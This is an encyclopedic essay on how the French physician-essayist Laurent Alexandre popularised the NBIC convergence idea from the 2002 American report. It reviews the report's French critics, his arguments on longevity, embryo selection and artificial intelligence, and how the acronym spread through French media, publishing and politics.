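# Laurent Alexandre and the NBIC convergence idea in French debate on technology

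## The 2002 American report and the French debate before Alexandre

Laurent Alexandre is a French urologist, entrepreneur and essayist. He co-founded the health website Doctissimo in 2000 and later headed the Belgian gene-sequencing company DNAVision. Since his 2011 book *La Mort de la mort* ("The death of death"), he has told a wide French public that a group of technologies called NBIC will postpone death, enhance human beings and produce machines that rival them. The acronym came from a 2002 American science-policy report, and French philosophers and activists had been arguing over it for seven years when his book appeared.

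NBIC stands for nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. "Convergence" is the claim that these fields are merging and that each speeds up the others. Human enhancement, in French *augmentation*, means using technology to raise healthy people's abilities above the normal range, rather than to treat the sick. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A person can believe in convergence, which is a forecast about research, without being a transhumanist, because transhumanism is partly a judgment about what is good. The title of the 2002 report combines a forecast with a goal.

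### The report and its reasoning

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, and the US Department of Commerce organised a workshop in Virginia on 3 and 4 December 2001. The resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, came out in June 2002 and as a book in 2003. Two NSF officials edited it: Mihail Roco, the agency's senior adviser for nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who had specialised in religious sects. The contributors included the former US House Speaker Newt Gingrich, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard and Michael Goldblatt of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

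The editors grouped the material into six themes: the overall potential of convergence, human cognition and communication, health and physical capabilities, group and societal outcomes, national security, and the unification of science and education. A notice in the volume states that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the US government.

The reasoning is easy to lose among the promises. The philosopher Xavier Guchet and the bioengineer Cécile Legallais laid it out in four steps (Guchet and Legallais (2019), in *Nanotechnology and Bioartificial Liver Engineering*):

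1. Everything that exists, bodies and brains included, is in the end an arrangement of matter at the nanometre scale.
2. Because matter is one at that scale, the separate sciences can join in a single picture of the world as a hierarchy of complex, connected systems. Human systems are among them.
3. Tools that handle the building blocks of all these systems will let engineers alter the systems and optimise them.
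4. The purpose of doing so is to raise human performance, whether biological, psychological, cognitive or social.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step, which comes close to saying that everything is made of atoms. The problems start with the third, because people can know what a thing is made of without knowing how to rebuild it. Guchet and Legallais use the liver as their test case. A liver cell's function depends on its position along the tiny channels that carry blood through the organ, because blood flow and oxygen vary from place to place. Engineers on the French project iLite therefore build clusters of liver cells, blood vessels and bile ducts separately, then try to assemble them on a scaffold. In 2019 no bioartificial liver could yet drain its own bile. Nanotechnology gives these engineers convenient ways to shape the scaffold, but it has not changed the basic concepts of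 their field.

The fourth step is a choice of goal and does not follow from the other three. Someone could accept those three and still want to spend the money on cleaner factories.

Roco and Bainbridge made the gains conditional on "proper attention to ethical issues and societal needs". Guchet and Legallais point out how much depends on this condition. For Plato and Aristotle, a craftsman was limited by the proper form of the object, the resistance of the material, the strength of his own body and the purpose the object had to serve. In the NBIC scheme the first three limits seem to have gone, leaving ethics, applied from outside, as the only restraint.

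Workshop participants listed twenty benefits that they expected within ten to twenty years, or between about 2012 and 2022. Fast interfaces between brains and machines would transform factory work, driving and war. The human body would become more durable, easier to repair and more resistant to ageing. Other proposals, which had no firm date, included the "Human Cognome Project", named after the effort to sequence the human genome, which would chart the structure and functions of the mind, and "the Communicator", which would remove barriers of language, distance and disability from group work. The editors suggested that the more distant future could bring world peace and a humanity linked like a single brain.

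"Cognitive science" in this scheme meant the study of the mind, including cognitive neuroscience, and any technologies that might come out of it. Advanced computing came under information technology, the I in NBIC. In a short verse in the report, cognitive scientists think something up, the nano people build it, the bio people put it into practice and the IT people keep it under control. In 2002 cognitive science was the least mature of the four fields as a source of technology, and the boldest promises depended on it most.

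### First assessments and the European reply

A month after the American report came out, the technology news site CNET wrote that some critics questioned whether its "sci-fi promises" could ever come true, while others feared that supersmart robots or genetically modified organisms might do more harm than good. In its July 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society dismissed most of the American report's contributions as closer to science fiction than serious science.

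The ethicist Bert Gordijn assessed the project at greater length in *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), published in the *Journal of Law, Medicine and Ethics*. He examined the claims that the project was new and that its prospects were extraordinarily good.

There are several reasons to doubt that the convergence idea was new. Gordijn traces the wish to surpass the human condition back to the Orphic religion of ancient Greece, with its ideal of becoming like God. The idea of synergy between fields also had recent forerunners. The biologist Lee Silver had coined "reprogenetics" for the union of reproductive medicine and genetics, and in 2001 the American policy institute RAND had published a study of how trends in biology, nanotechnology and materials would combine with information technology. Advances in one field were already helping others. Faster computers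 had sped up the sequencing of the human genome and made new kinds of brain imaging possible, and neuroscience had in turn inspired artificial neural networks. In this modest sense, convergence fairly described ordinary research rather than a new era.

Gordijn notes that direct links from brain to brain would require a far better understanding of how the brain forms thoughts. Without it, any interface would have to go through the senses, for example as text scrolling before the eyes. He also found that the contributors disagreed about what "convergence" meant. One of them, the futurist James Canton, seemed to use it to mean the opposite of reductionism. The programme continued, with further workshops in Los Angeles, New York and Hawaii between 2003 and 2005. Critics abroad objected, but much of the American nanotechnology community accepted human enhancement as an inspiring aim.

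The European Commission responded in 2004 through an expert group whose rapporteur was the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann. The group kept the idea of convergence but dropped the goal of improving human performance in general. As Guchet and Legallais summarise it, the Europeans wanted a series of separate research programmes, each starting from a social need, in the service of a "knowledge society". They favoured engineering *for* the body and mind over engineering *of* the body and mind. A programme that starts from a need can be judged by whether it meets that need, but it is hard to say what would count as failure in a programme to optimise humanity.

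In his 2011 review of ten years of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme he had helped create, Roco also no longer presented human enhancement as the guiding vision of convergence, though convergence itself remained the goal. He wrote that the field had matured and that extreme positions, triumphant or catastrophic, had become marginal. Alexandre's book, published the same year, brought the enhancement half of the 2002 vision to a mass readership just when one of the 2002 report's two editors had stopped presenting it as the main aim.

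### Jean-Pierre Dupuy and "nanoethics"

The acronym NBIC reached France through philosophy. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy taught at the École polytechnique and at Stanford, and sat on the Conseil général des mines, a senior advisory body of state engineers. In February 2004 he explained the acronym in *Annales des Mines*, a journal by and for French engineers and officials. Dupuy (2004) called the American report an official document without mentioning its notice about whose opinions it contained. He wrote that Bainbridge campaigned in his private life for transhumanism, including the hope of achieving immortality by copying the brain's contents into computer memory. According to Dupuy, Bainbridge expected established religions to resist and called for secret societies to overcome their resistance.

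Dupuy also accused scientists of double talk. He wrote that they promise the end of cancer and hunger when they want money, but describe the same work as modest and ordinary when critics raise its dangers. His best evidence came from Michel Lannoo, head of physics and mathematics at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, who had said in print that he bought 25 copies of *Engines of Creation* for his laboratory. In that book, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagines tiny machines that build almost anything atom by atom. But by 2004, French promoters of nanotechnology were calling his ideas unserious.

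The article's central argument is about the word "risk". A risk requires a possible harm that people agree is a harm, some degree of likelihood, and a population whose preferences can be used to measure the damage. The American report promised a "change of civilisation". Nobody can say whether such a change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects on everyone's satisfaction. The French research ministry's proposal to judge nanotechnology by weighing risks against benefits therefore misses what matters most.

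Dupuy thinks it misses questions of power, such as the control of a few firms over the means of producing and reproducing life, and a change in the idea of nature. If people come to know nature by remaking it, they end up knowing only what they have made, and the line between scientist and engineer disappears. He sees a similar problem in ethics. Engineers gain immense power to choose while coming to see human beings as machines, and Dupuy asks in whose name a machine would choose.

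Dupuy (2004) made the case in *Quand les technologies convergeront*, published that September in the foresight journal *Futuribles*. According to the journal's summary, he describes the promoters of convergence as a grave threat that demands an urgent response. This is in tension with the claim that nobody can say whether the change is good or bad.

Dupuy gave the theory its fullest form in early 2006 in *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies*, where he replied to Philip Ball, a science writer for *Nature*. Ball had argued that nanotechnology raises no new ethical problems, since chemists had been rearranging matter for two centuries and other fields faced the same questions of safety, fairness and military use. He added that nanotechnology was not even a single discipline with coherent aims. Dupuy conceded little of this and answered that the unity of NBIC lies in a "metaphysical research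 programme", the philosopher Karl Popper's term for the untestable assumptions that guide a science. Here the assumption is that nature, life and mind all work like algorithms, meaning fixed rules for processing information.

Dupuy finds it odd that a programme meant to put the mind back into nature begins by redescribing nature as something a mind would produce. He compares this to the clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and dragged the piano to the stool. Dupuy's example is the futurist Damien Broderick, who described early life on Earth as a mass of genetic algorithms, a kind of computer program that people invented only in the twentieth century.

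Ball's objection withstands this reply better than Dupuy allows. A worldview shared by promoters is evidence about the promoters, and a laboratory that makes better catalysts may owe nothing to it. But Dupuy also held that such dreams affect the world, because people dream a science before they do it. He therefore rejected the Royal Society's separation of serious science from science fiction, while admitting that most of the technologies did not yet exist. His method works well for interpreting a document like the 2002 report, but it does not help a reader judge whether the promises will come true.

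### The opposition in Grenoble

The fiercest French criticism came from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of radical critics of technology who would later attack Alexandre by name. The group is based in Grenoble, a centre of French nanotechnology research with a large site of the atomic energy commission (CEA). *Minime introduction aux nanotechnologies*, its tract from about 2005, opens by calling NBIC "avant tout un projet de pouvoir" (above all a project of power). According to the group, an American technical caste had conceived NBIC to master the material processes of all life, and France was copying it for profit and for the army.

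The tract links the project to the atomic bomb through two scientists who worked on it. They are Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture is the usual starting point for histories of nanotechnology, and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of self-copying machines Drexler used. A further chapter ties the project to a tradition of eugenics among scientists. This is mostly guilt by association. Feynman's work on the bomb does not show what a nanotechnologist in Grenoble wanted 46 years later. The group's case is stronger where it quotes people in charge. It quotes a CEA project director, who doubted that any normal scientist would recognise himself in Drexler's visions, alongside the same remark by Lannoo that Dupuy had used.

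The tract also recounts Drexler's promises at length, including the end of ageing, which he treated as a disease, and indefinite good health through machines that repair cells. Some six years before Alexandre's first book, French readers could thus find its central theme in a pamphlet written against that theme. Pièces et main d'œuvre said it would deal less with whether the programme was realistic than with its aims and what it had already achieved, and it did not try to show that the promise was empty. The group warned that people had grown complacent in the false belief that the programme was impossible.

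The quarrel became national in 2009 and 2010, when the French state organised a series of public meetings on nanotechnology. Opponents disrupted several of them, and the organisers cancelled some.

By then the French argument had settled on who controls such research and whether society could still steer it. Dupuy thought a moratorium naive, because it would have to be worldwide and the forces behind the technologies would quickly defeat it. He asked for permanent monitoring by several disciplines that would keep pace with the research. Human enhancement concerned him much less. In the 2006 paper he called the ethical problem of a wholly man-made nature far larger than questions about improving particular mental abilities. Neither that paper nor the *Annales des Mines* article contains a forecast of life expectancy or a timetable for any treatment. The best-known French critics had taken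 the American promises seriously as a danger, and had left others to ask whether and when medicine could fulfil them.

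## What Alexandre's books and interviews say about NBIC

Alexandre put numbers and dates on promises that his French predecessors had treated mainly as a threat. The publisher of his *La mort de la mort* (2011) said that life expectancy would probably at least double during the century, and asked what would become of French pensions once it reached 180 years. The causes the publisher listed included genomics, gene therapy, stem cells, nanomedicine and the merging of humans with machines. The list did not include artificial intelligence, and the acronym NBIC did not appear.

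Alexandre used the acronym freely with professional audiences. Around 2014, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La révolution NBIC aura-t-elle lieu ?*, he told a pharmacists' forum in Paris that NBIC was shaping the twenty-first century as cars, telephones, chemistry and electricity had shaped the twentieth. He added that France had led the world in those older technologies but was absent from the new ones.

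### The argument, step by step

Alexandre makes his case in pieces across many talks and books. Much of it is in *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2024) ("Do robots make love?"), his debate with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, first published in 2016. More is in Alexandre's *La guerre des intelligences* (2017) ("The war of intelligences"), which the neuroradiologist Luc Picard summarised in a review, *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018). Put in order, the argument has seven steps.

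1. The four fields converge. His best case is a blood test for pregnant women. Software separates the DNA of the fetus from the mother's, so doctors can read the future child's genome without amniocentesis, which he says causes a miscarriage in 0.5 to 1 per cent of cases. Computing here really does extend what biologists can do. Alexandre also assumes that such pairings add up to one movement of all four fields, though this test owes nothing to cognitive science.

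2. Progress is exponential: it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. NBIC supplies one spectacular curve, the price of sequencing. Alexandre told the pharmacists that the first human genome had cost $3 billion and a new one cost $1,000. In the dialogue he describes a fall by a factor of three million in ten years, which means a halving every five or six months. The comparison flatters the trend, because the $3 billion paid for a thirteen-year research programme and the $1,000 for one more run of a finished method. He further assumes that treatments will improve as fast as instruments. Reading a genome cheaply does not tell anyone how to slow ageing.

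3. Medicine passes from repair to enhancement. NBIC contributes implants and therapies that need not stop at normal performance. The added assumption is that people will want the surplus and that no law will hold them back.

4. Lives lengthen greatly. Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that a person who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death. He expected several extra decades of life by 2050, thought that living 200 years would soon be ordinary, and believed some people might reach a thousand. The nine months correspond to a life expectancy that rises by three months a year. Over 35 years, that pace adds about nine years. Nearly all of the forecast therefore depends on a sharp acceleration, which NBIC would have to produce through treatments for ageing itself: gene therapy and stem cells by 2020, in his timetable, and nanomedicine by 2025.

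5. Parents select embryos. Cheap sequencing lets them compare the embryos that in vitro fertilisation produces. Alexandre calls diagnosis during pregnancy the "elimination of the worst" and choice before implantation the "selection of the best". He assumes that genes settle much of what parents care about. According to Picard, he attributes at least half of intelligence to DNA and writes that everything happens before birth. But such a figure describes differences between people across a population. It does not give the gain from choosing among a handful of embryos from the same couple.

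6. Countries that permit enhancement gain power. Alexandre cites the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for an estimate that embryo selection could raise a country's IQ by 60 points in a few decades. He also gives polling figures: 13 per cent of the French approve of acting on fetuses to raise children's IQ, against 38 per cent of Indians and 39 per cent of Chinese. NBIC provides only the tools here. The rest is a theory of geopolitics, in which approval in a poll turns into mass use of in vitro fertilisation and national power follows average IQ.

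7. Humans must keep up with machines. Computing supplies the rival, while biotechnology and brain implants supply the means of resisting it. Alexandre assumes that people and machines compete on a single scale of intelligence. He does not hold to this throughout: in 2017 he also proposed a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", which would measure how well a person works alongside the machines.

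Alexandre's argument moves from laboratory research to predictions about how parents, voters and governments will behave, and evidence of convergence does little to support those predictions. A reader could accept everything he says about sequencing and still expect most couples to go on conceiving children in the usual way.

### The artificial retina

Alexandre and Besnier, the critic of the pair, both signed the prologue of their book. In it they define NBIC by its usual four fields and write that the "explosion" of these fields makes it possible to modify, improve and surpass the human being. They call their disagreement fundamental, but it concerns what people should do with this power.

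In the opening chapter, on whether humanity should improve the species, Alexandre starts with age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina. He writes that it already affects more than a million people in France and will affect one French person in three. He sees two ways to treat it. Surgeons can implant electronics in the retina, or in the cortex with a link to a tiny camera, much as cochlear implants treat deafness. Biologists can use stem cells or gene therapy, and he cites an experimental treatment from early 2012 that partly restored the sight of three patients with an inherited form of blindness. He admits that the implants give only poor vision, but hopes for models with tens of thousands of pixels before 2025. He presents electronics and biology more as competing ways to solve a problem than as merging technologies.

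Besnier agrees that nobody should give up such treatments, but asks whether people must therefore accept everything they can do. He quotes the physicist Dennis Gabor's maxim that whatever is technically feasible deserves to be done, whatever the ethical consequences. Besnier thinks this maxim has the force of law among worshippers of the market, and that ethics committees struggle against it.

Alexandre says he supports the culture of innovation: "Nous irons plus loin parce que nous le pourrons" (we will go further because we can). He argues that in 2080 no one will imprison blind people for wanting an artificial retina that gives them better than normal sight. He concludes that the line between repaired and enhanced humans will fade, and that medicine will cross it within a few decades. He adds that vaccinated people are already enhanced.

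The example is well chosen, because a blind patient has an undisputed claim to treatment and no surgeon would deliberately blur an implant to keep the patient's vision average. But Alexandre draws too much from it. The only alternative to permission he mentions is prison, and the person asking began blind. The example doesn't settle whether a sighted person may have a healthy eye replaced, whether public health insurance should pay for it or whether an employer may demand it. A country could answer no to each of these questions without jailing anybody. The remark about vaccines also weakens his case, because if vaccination counts as enhancement, then enhancement is more than two centuries old and did not need NBIC.

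Besnier follows Rousseau in defining the human being as perfectible rather than fixed in nature. He calls himself modern and at ease with technology, but he objects to Alexandre's idea of improvement. In Plato's *Protagoras*, fire and the crafts are not enough for human beings to survive together, so Zeus also sends them the art of politics. Besnier takes the story to mean that people need language and argument to decide what their tools are for. When Alexandre brings up IQ, Besnier calls it a fetish from another age. Alexandre responds to Besnier's question about who ought to win with a prediction about who will. He says that, like it or not, Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon are shaping tomorrow's humanity.

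### What he predicts and what he wants

The publisher of the 2011 book promised an analysis "sans prendre parti" (without taking sides), and in the same text called the step from the repaired to the enhanced human inevitable. Alexandre's later statements also combine detachment with certainty about what will happen. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that he was distancing himself from transhumanist ideas, but also quoted him on the "barbarians of the new technologies", whom he still expected to take medical power away from doctors.

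In the dialogue he takes a similar approach to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born. He argues that French society is already on a "eugenic slide" because 97 per cent of cases of Down's syndrome end in a medical termination. He says he does not make light of this collective decision, and he describes people with the condition as gentle and free from suffering. He calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that nobody noticed, and adds "et je m'en désole" (and I am sorry about it). But he asks why society would act differently with other conditions, and how politicians could stop parents from preferring gifted children.

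The regret may well be sincere, but it does not affect the argument. If rival countries and other parents will use enhancement anyway, a reader has a reason to accept it without judging it to be good. The French bioethics site Genethique has quoted remarks by Alexandre that show the same ambiguity. In *Could human intelligence be genetically modified before long*, he asks whether medicine should only correct genetic anomalies or, "in keeping with the transhumanist view", raise people's capacities. In *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), he says that in vitro fertilisation can serve either medicine or enhancement.

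By 2023 Alexandre was making recommendations. In an article on schools and ChatGPT for the French journal Revue Politique, he writes that France should break the genetic determination of intelligence by 2050 rather than deny it. He argues for universal brain development instead of a universal basic income. He asks whether intellectual elites have the moral right to forbid families of modest means to raise their babies' IQ, and accuses "neuroconservatives" who refuse such methods of leading France towards revolution. He believes that richer and cleverer people already have an advantage that school cannot remove, so for the sake of equality the state should give everyone the biological means to catch up. His 2023 position on children's intelligence is transhumanist in the usual sense, even if he keeps his distance from the movement.

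Alexandre does set limits. Picard notes that the 2017 book treats protecting the brain from manipulation as the essential ethical task, and that Alexandre doubts whether a human being can be reduced to a program, whether in DNA or in a computer. In chapter headings in the 2023 edition, Alexandre warns that hastening the death of death puts humanity in mortal danger and insists that connecting to "the matrix" must remain optional.

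### What the letters stand for

The 2002 acronym already included artificial intelligence under information technology. In Alexandre's texts and in reports of his talks, one or more of the letters sometimes stand for artificial intelligence instead of their original fields.

| Where | How the fields appear |
|---|---|
| Le Quotidien du Médecin, after 2013 | nanosciences, biology, information technology, cognitive sciences |
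| Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, about 2014 | nanotechnologies, biotechnologies, artificial intelligence, cognitive sciences |
| Alexandre and Besnier, prologue | nanotechnologies, biotechnologies, information technology, cognitive science |
| Alexandre and Besnier, introduction to the first chapter | nanotechnologies, biotechnologies, artificial intelligence |
| Revue Politique, 2023 | nanotechnologies, biotechnologies, information technology, cognitive sciences |

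Some of this is probably loose wording. Journalists wrote the two newspaper versions, and the unsigned chapter introduction replaces the prologue's computing and cognitive science with artificial intelligence. Alexandre himself returns to the standard four fields later in that chapter and again in 2023, so the definition did not change steadily in one direction. The substitution still matters to the argument because a programme to enhance the brain needs cognitive science, while artificial intelligence can advance without explaining the brain. In Alexandre's account, competition from artificial intelligence is also what makes enhancement urgent.

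### From NBIC to artificial intelligence

Alexandre's emphasis began to change well before ChatGPT. In the subtitle of his 2017 book, he promised to explain how artificial intelligence would revolutionise education, and Picard summarised the book without using the acronym NBIC. Biology was still central to its argument. Alexandre expected the minimum IQ for competing with machines to rise sharply from the 2030s. He foresaw humanity splitting into a very intelligent group and a group that would count as mentally deficient by comparison. He also expected the conflict between bioconservatives and transhumanists to replace the one between left and right. His remedy was to "democratise" biological intelligence as fast as industry produced the artificial kind. In 2019, he published *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* with the conservative politician Jean-François Copé. Its publisher named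 artificial intelligence alone as the force that would upset everything.

Alexandre's *La guerre des intelligences* (2023) reworked the 2017 book for "the age of ChatGPT" and grew from 339 pages to 473. Librarians shelved the first edition under teaching methods and the new one under artificial intelligence. More than thirty headings in the table of contents of the Brazilian translation, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024), mention ChatGPT. One mentions NBIC, describing the Yellow Vests, the French protest movement of 2018, as the first social crisis of "the NBIC era". Alexandre still covers enhancement, placing a "transhumanist school" between 2040 and 2060, with chapters on embryo selection and Elon Musk's brain implants.

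In his Revue Politique article, Alexandre spells out NBIC and uses the acronym five times, always for what humans will do to themselves or to the world: manage and alter pupils' brains, push back death and conquer space. He attributes the pressure to do so to ChatGPT. He credits GPT-4 with a verbal IQ of 155 and says that ChatGPT's IQ is rising by three points a month. He writes that competition from such machines will drive parents to enhance their children because they will see no other way to secure them a future. In his talks of the early 2010s, he presented artificial intelligence as one part of the NBIC revolution, but by 2023 he was presenting artificial intelligence as the revolution and NBIC as the means of surviving it.

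This version has a timing problem that the older one lacked. Alexandre writes that it takes thirty years to produce an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to educate an artificial intelligence. A child born from an embryo selected in 2040 will start work in the 2060s. Alexandre recommends embryo selection so that humans can compete with AI, but if machines improve month by month, it will be too slow, and only implants in living brains could act quickly enough.

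His advice after 2023 no longer relies on biology. In de Pape's *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, an interview about *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), his book with the essayist Olivier Babeau, he recommends self-teaching, very short courses and learning to direct AI systems. He says that if he were 18, he would start a company at once. In the 2010s, he told doctors that within fifteen or twenty years they would do the work of nurses and sign prescriptions written by machines. In What's Up Doc's *Les études de médecine ne servent à rien* (2025), he concluded that young people should not enter medical school, because they would lose ten years of their lives.

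In 2026 he co-wrote a book on the coming French presidential election, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"). *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA* (Colombain, 2026) quotes him as saying, when he presented the book in November, that artificial intelligence would surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027. In the longer text of the interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* (2026), he makes the slightly weaker claim that it would surpass nearly all humans. He wants the next president to replace ministers, prefects, ambassadors and senior officials who do not understand the technology. He does not mention NBIC, embryos, implants or longer lives. This is unsurprising in a short interview about an election, so it is weaker evidence than the structure of the 2023 article.

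In the interview, Alexandre also changes his position on what keeping up with machines requires. In 2023 he had wanted schools to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT by 2050. In the interview he says that artificial intelligence could, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He describes it as an intelligent species that may become far superior to humanity, and wants to forbid it to improve itself without supervision or make decisions without human permission.

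## How the idea travelled through French media, publishing and politics

On 6 October 2012 Alexandre gave an eleven-minute talk on the retreat of death at TEDxParis, a French offshoot of the American TED conferences. Its title was a question about whether immortality was close. Le Quotidien du médecin later reported an audience of more than a million for one of his talks, in which he promised lives of a thousand years. The philosopher Gabriel Dorthe writes in *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019) that the TEDxParis video had 1,327,009 views on YouTube in September 2018.

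If each of those views came from a different person living in France, about one in fifty inhabitants would have watched. The true share must be smaller, because some people watch twice and others watch from Brussels or Geneva. The view count also doesn't show how many viewers stayed to the end or came away expecting to live longer.

Press columns gave Alexandre a steadier audience. He had one in the weekly *L'Express* by about 2018 and was still writing there in 2019. The geneticist Axel Kahn, who was then campaigning against him, complained that he praised transhumanism in almost one article a week, but this was an impression, not a count. Alexandre also wrote a column in *Le Monde* for several years, until 2018, according to *Intelligence artificielle & technofascisme*, an October 2023 pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre. The Grenoble activists, who wanted to embarrass the newspaper, think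 he owed much of his fame to that column. Dorthe dates his fame to the 2011 book, after which interviews multiplied and journalists began to treat him as an expert. The two accounts may both be right, as a successful book can win its author a column. Neither indicates how many columns mentioned NBIC.

No reliable sales figures for Alexandre's books seem to be public. Dorthe adds that Alexandre spoke to the employers' federation MEDEF and at the French Senate. He lists the Senate among the clubs and decision-making circles where Alexandre lectured, and does not mention a formal hearing. Such an invitation shows little beyond the fact that Alexandre had access to these circles.

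### A researcher inside the transhumanist association

Dorthe's doctoral thesis, for the universities of Lausanne and Paris 1, is the closest independent study of how the idea fared in France. He spent years as an "embedded" researcher in the Association française transhumaniste (AFT), the main organisation of self-described transhumanists in France. He sat in on its meetings, read its internal emails and forum posts, and recorded long interviews. He also interviewed Alexandre in January 2013.

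Dorthe openly discusses the drawbacks of his method. He knew that the activists would read what he wrote about them, and he accepted the risk of being won over. In November 2014 he gave the introductory lecture at a conference in Paris that the AFT helped organise. He is much harder on Alexandre than on the activists, and calls his role in the public debate devastating because it locks everyone into two opposing camps. Dorthe's counts and quotations deserve more trust than his verdicts on Alexandre. Since he studied activists, he can say little about the million people who watched the video.

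Dorthe observes that Alexandre's media presence achieved more in a few weeks than the AFT had in years of effort. He gives no count of press articles to support this, though he knew the AFT's efforts at first hand. He sees a precedent in 2004, when the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas. Dorthe argues that this attack did more for the movement's visibility than anything the movement had done itself. Alexandre, also an outsider, was friendlier to the movement than Fukuyama but refused to be called a transhumanist. AFT members welcomed *La Mort de la mort*, where they found many of their favourite themes, but were less happy with his description of them. Alexandre had written that transhumanism was a very egalitarian ideology of the left. In an internal email in August 2012, one of the association's leaders called this a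 deliberate lie told for tactical reasons.

Dorthe found that most of the activists had never read the 2002 American report, and neither had many of their critics. Yet activists often told him that they had come to transhumanism by discovering "les NBIC", usually through the media, blogs, social networks or science fiction. In its own presentation text, the AFT says that NBIC convergence makes human enhancement possible. But the N stayed in the acronym after people had stopped talking about nanotechnology. When AFT members reviewed their website in August 2017, they found almost nothing on the subject.

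In the autumn of 2015, the AFT's leaders were drafting proposals for a think tank's list of ideas for a "digital France". One leader wanted to present the digital revolution as part of NBIC convergence, but a newcomer to the group objected that NBIC was more of a slogan than a well-defined concept. Dorthe reports that many scientists in the fields concerned took the same view and found the term useful mainly for persuading funding agencies.

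Transhumanists outside France could easily do without the acronym NBIC. It does not appear in the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's international charter, or in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the best-known book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who preferred GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. According to Dorthe, Alexandre became the acronym's champion in France. Dorthe counted it 142 times in *La Mort de la mort*, a book of just over 400 pages, which is about once every three pages. Alexandre attributes the phrase "grande convergence NBIC" to unnamed specialists and never cites the American report, so his readers could learn the acronym without learning that it came from a government workshop with a programme to promote.

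### The acronym in other hands

The clearest case of the NBIC idea spreading with Alexandre's name attached comes from Switzerland. In *You'll be living in a dizzying future*, published in the magazine *Le Regard Libre*, Nicolas Jutzet credits his title to Alexandre and refers readers to Alexandre's column "Lettre à mes enfants" ("Letter to my children"). He explains the four fields, warns of a coming "tsunami" that elected politicians have not noticed, and sets "bioconservatives" against people who will embrace the change. Jutzet also writes that he thinks the hope of living several centuries is real. This is evidence of belief, which view counts don't provide, but it comes from only one columnist.

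Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister, was the second famous figure to take up the theme, in *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016). Dorthe shows that Ferry admired Alexandre's book, with a reservation about its "transhumanist fervour", and quoted from it at length on the weakening of natural selection in comfortable societies. Ferry shares Alexandre's dislike of the precautionary principle and also uses flood imagery, writing that banning Uber's drivers is like trying to stop the Amazon with a tea strainer. He had another source for NBIC in the 2002 report, which he discusses directly and treats as transhumanist ideals turned into a government programme. Ferry's main demand, unlike Alexandre's, is regulation, though he half despairs of it because the technologies move too fast for parliaments, are barely understood by politicians and voters, and are backed by enormous businesses.

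Béatrice Jousset-Couturier, who was affiliated with the AFT, drew heavily on both men for *Le transhumanisme*, published the same year. Alexandre had joked that TGV, the French high-speed train, stood for "Transgression à Grande Vitesse" (high-speed transgression). Jousset-Couturier wrote of a "TGV 2.0" that was already pulling everyone's destiny behind it. This image is better evidence of borrowing than the acronym NBIC, which any author could have taken from the Americans.

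The same test helps with a chemist who named no source at all. In January 2015 L'Actualité chimique (2015), a magazine for French chemists, printed a column by Jean-Claude Bernier under the title "Connaissez-vous les NBIC ?" ("Do you know the NBICs?"). Until recently, Bernier jokes, he had known only Bic pens and the television series *NCIS*. Then he read a few books and heard a few talks. He does not say whose, but much in the column is familiar from Alexandre:

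- the fall in the price of reading a genome
- death retreating by three months a year
- the word "technomédecine", which is in the subtitle of *La Mort de la mort*
- a coming struggle between "bioprogressistes" and "bioconservateurs"

None of these alone proves that Bernier drew on Alexandre. The genome prices were common knowledge, and Dorthe notes that bioethicists and transhumanists were already using the opposition between the two camps when Alexandre adopted it. But together they make it likely that Bernier had read or heard Alexandre, or someone who had.

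Bernier also adapted the idea for his readers. He makes chemistry the common base of all four fields, since chemists supply the nanomaterials, modify the DNA and etch the circuits, and the brain itself works through chemistry. He bases his forecast on Google, which he says aims to add twenty years to the average life by 2035. He calculates that a baby born in 2014 would be 86 in 2100, and could reach 106 with Google's twenty years. He thus repeated the argument without accepting its most extravagant number, a lifespan of a thousand years.

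Annick Jacq (2016) explained NBIC convergence to a Protestant parish in Paris without relying on Alexandre. Her talk, *Le transhumanisme, les N.B.I.C*, opened a course for the parish of Auteuil on 3 December 2016, and the written version also covers events of 2017. She takes the term NBIC directly from the 2002 report, which she quotes in her own translation, and describes who its two editors were. She mentions Alexandre once, as the "très médiatisé" (much publicised) surgeon who prophesies almost eternal life, and links to his TEDxParis talk. She uses him as an example of what the promoters of convergence dream about, and argues that such promises steer public research money whether or not anyone can keep them.

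### What politicians took up

Alexandre's best-documented political contacts are with the Rassemblement National (RN), Marine Le Pen's far-right party, though he had also written a book with the conservative Jean-François Copé. In a 2019 article in *L'Express*, he called Le Pen the party leader who had thought hardest about biotechnology and cognitive science, two of the four NBIC fields. When the party later invited him to speak, the subject was artificial intelligence.

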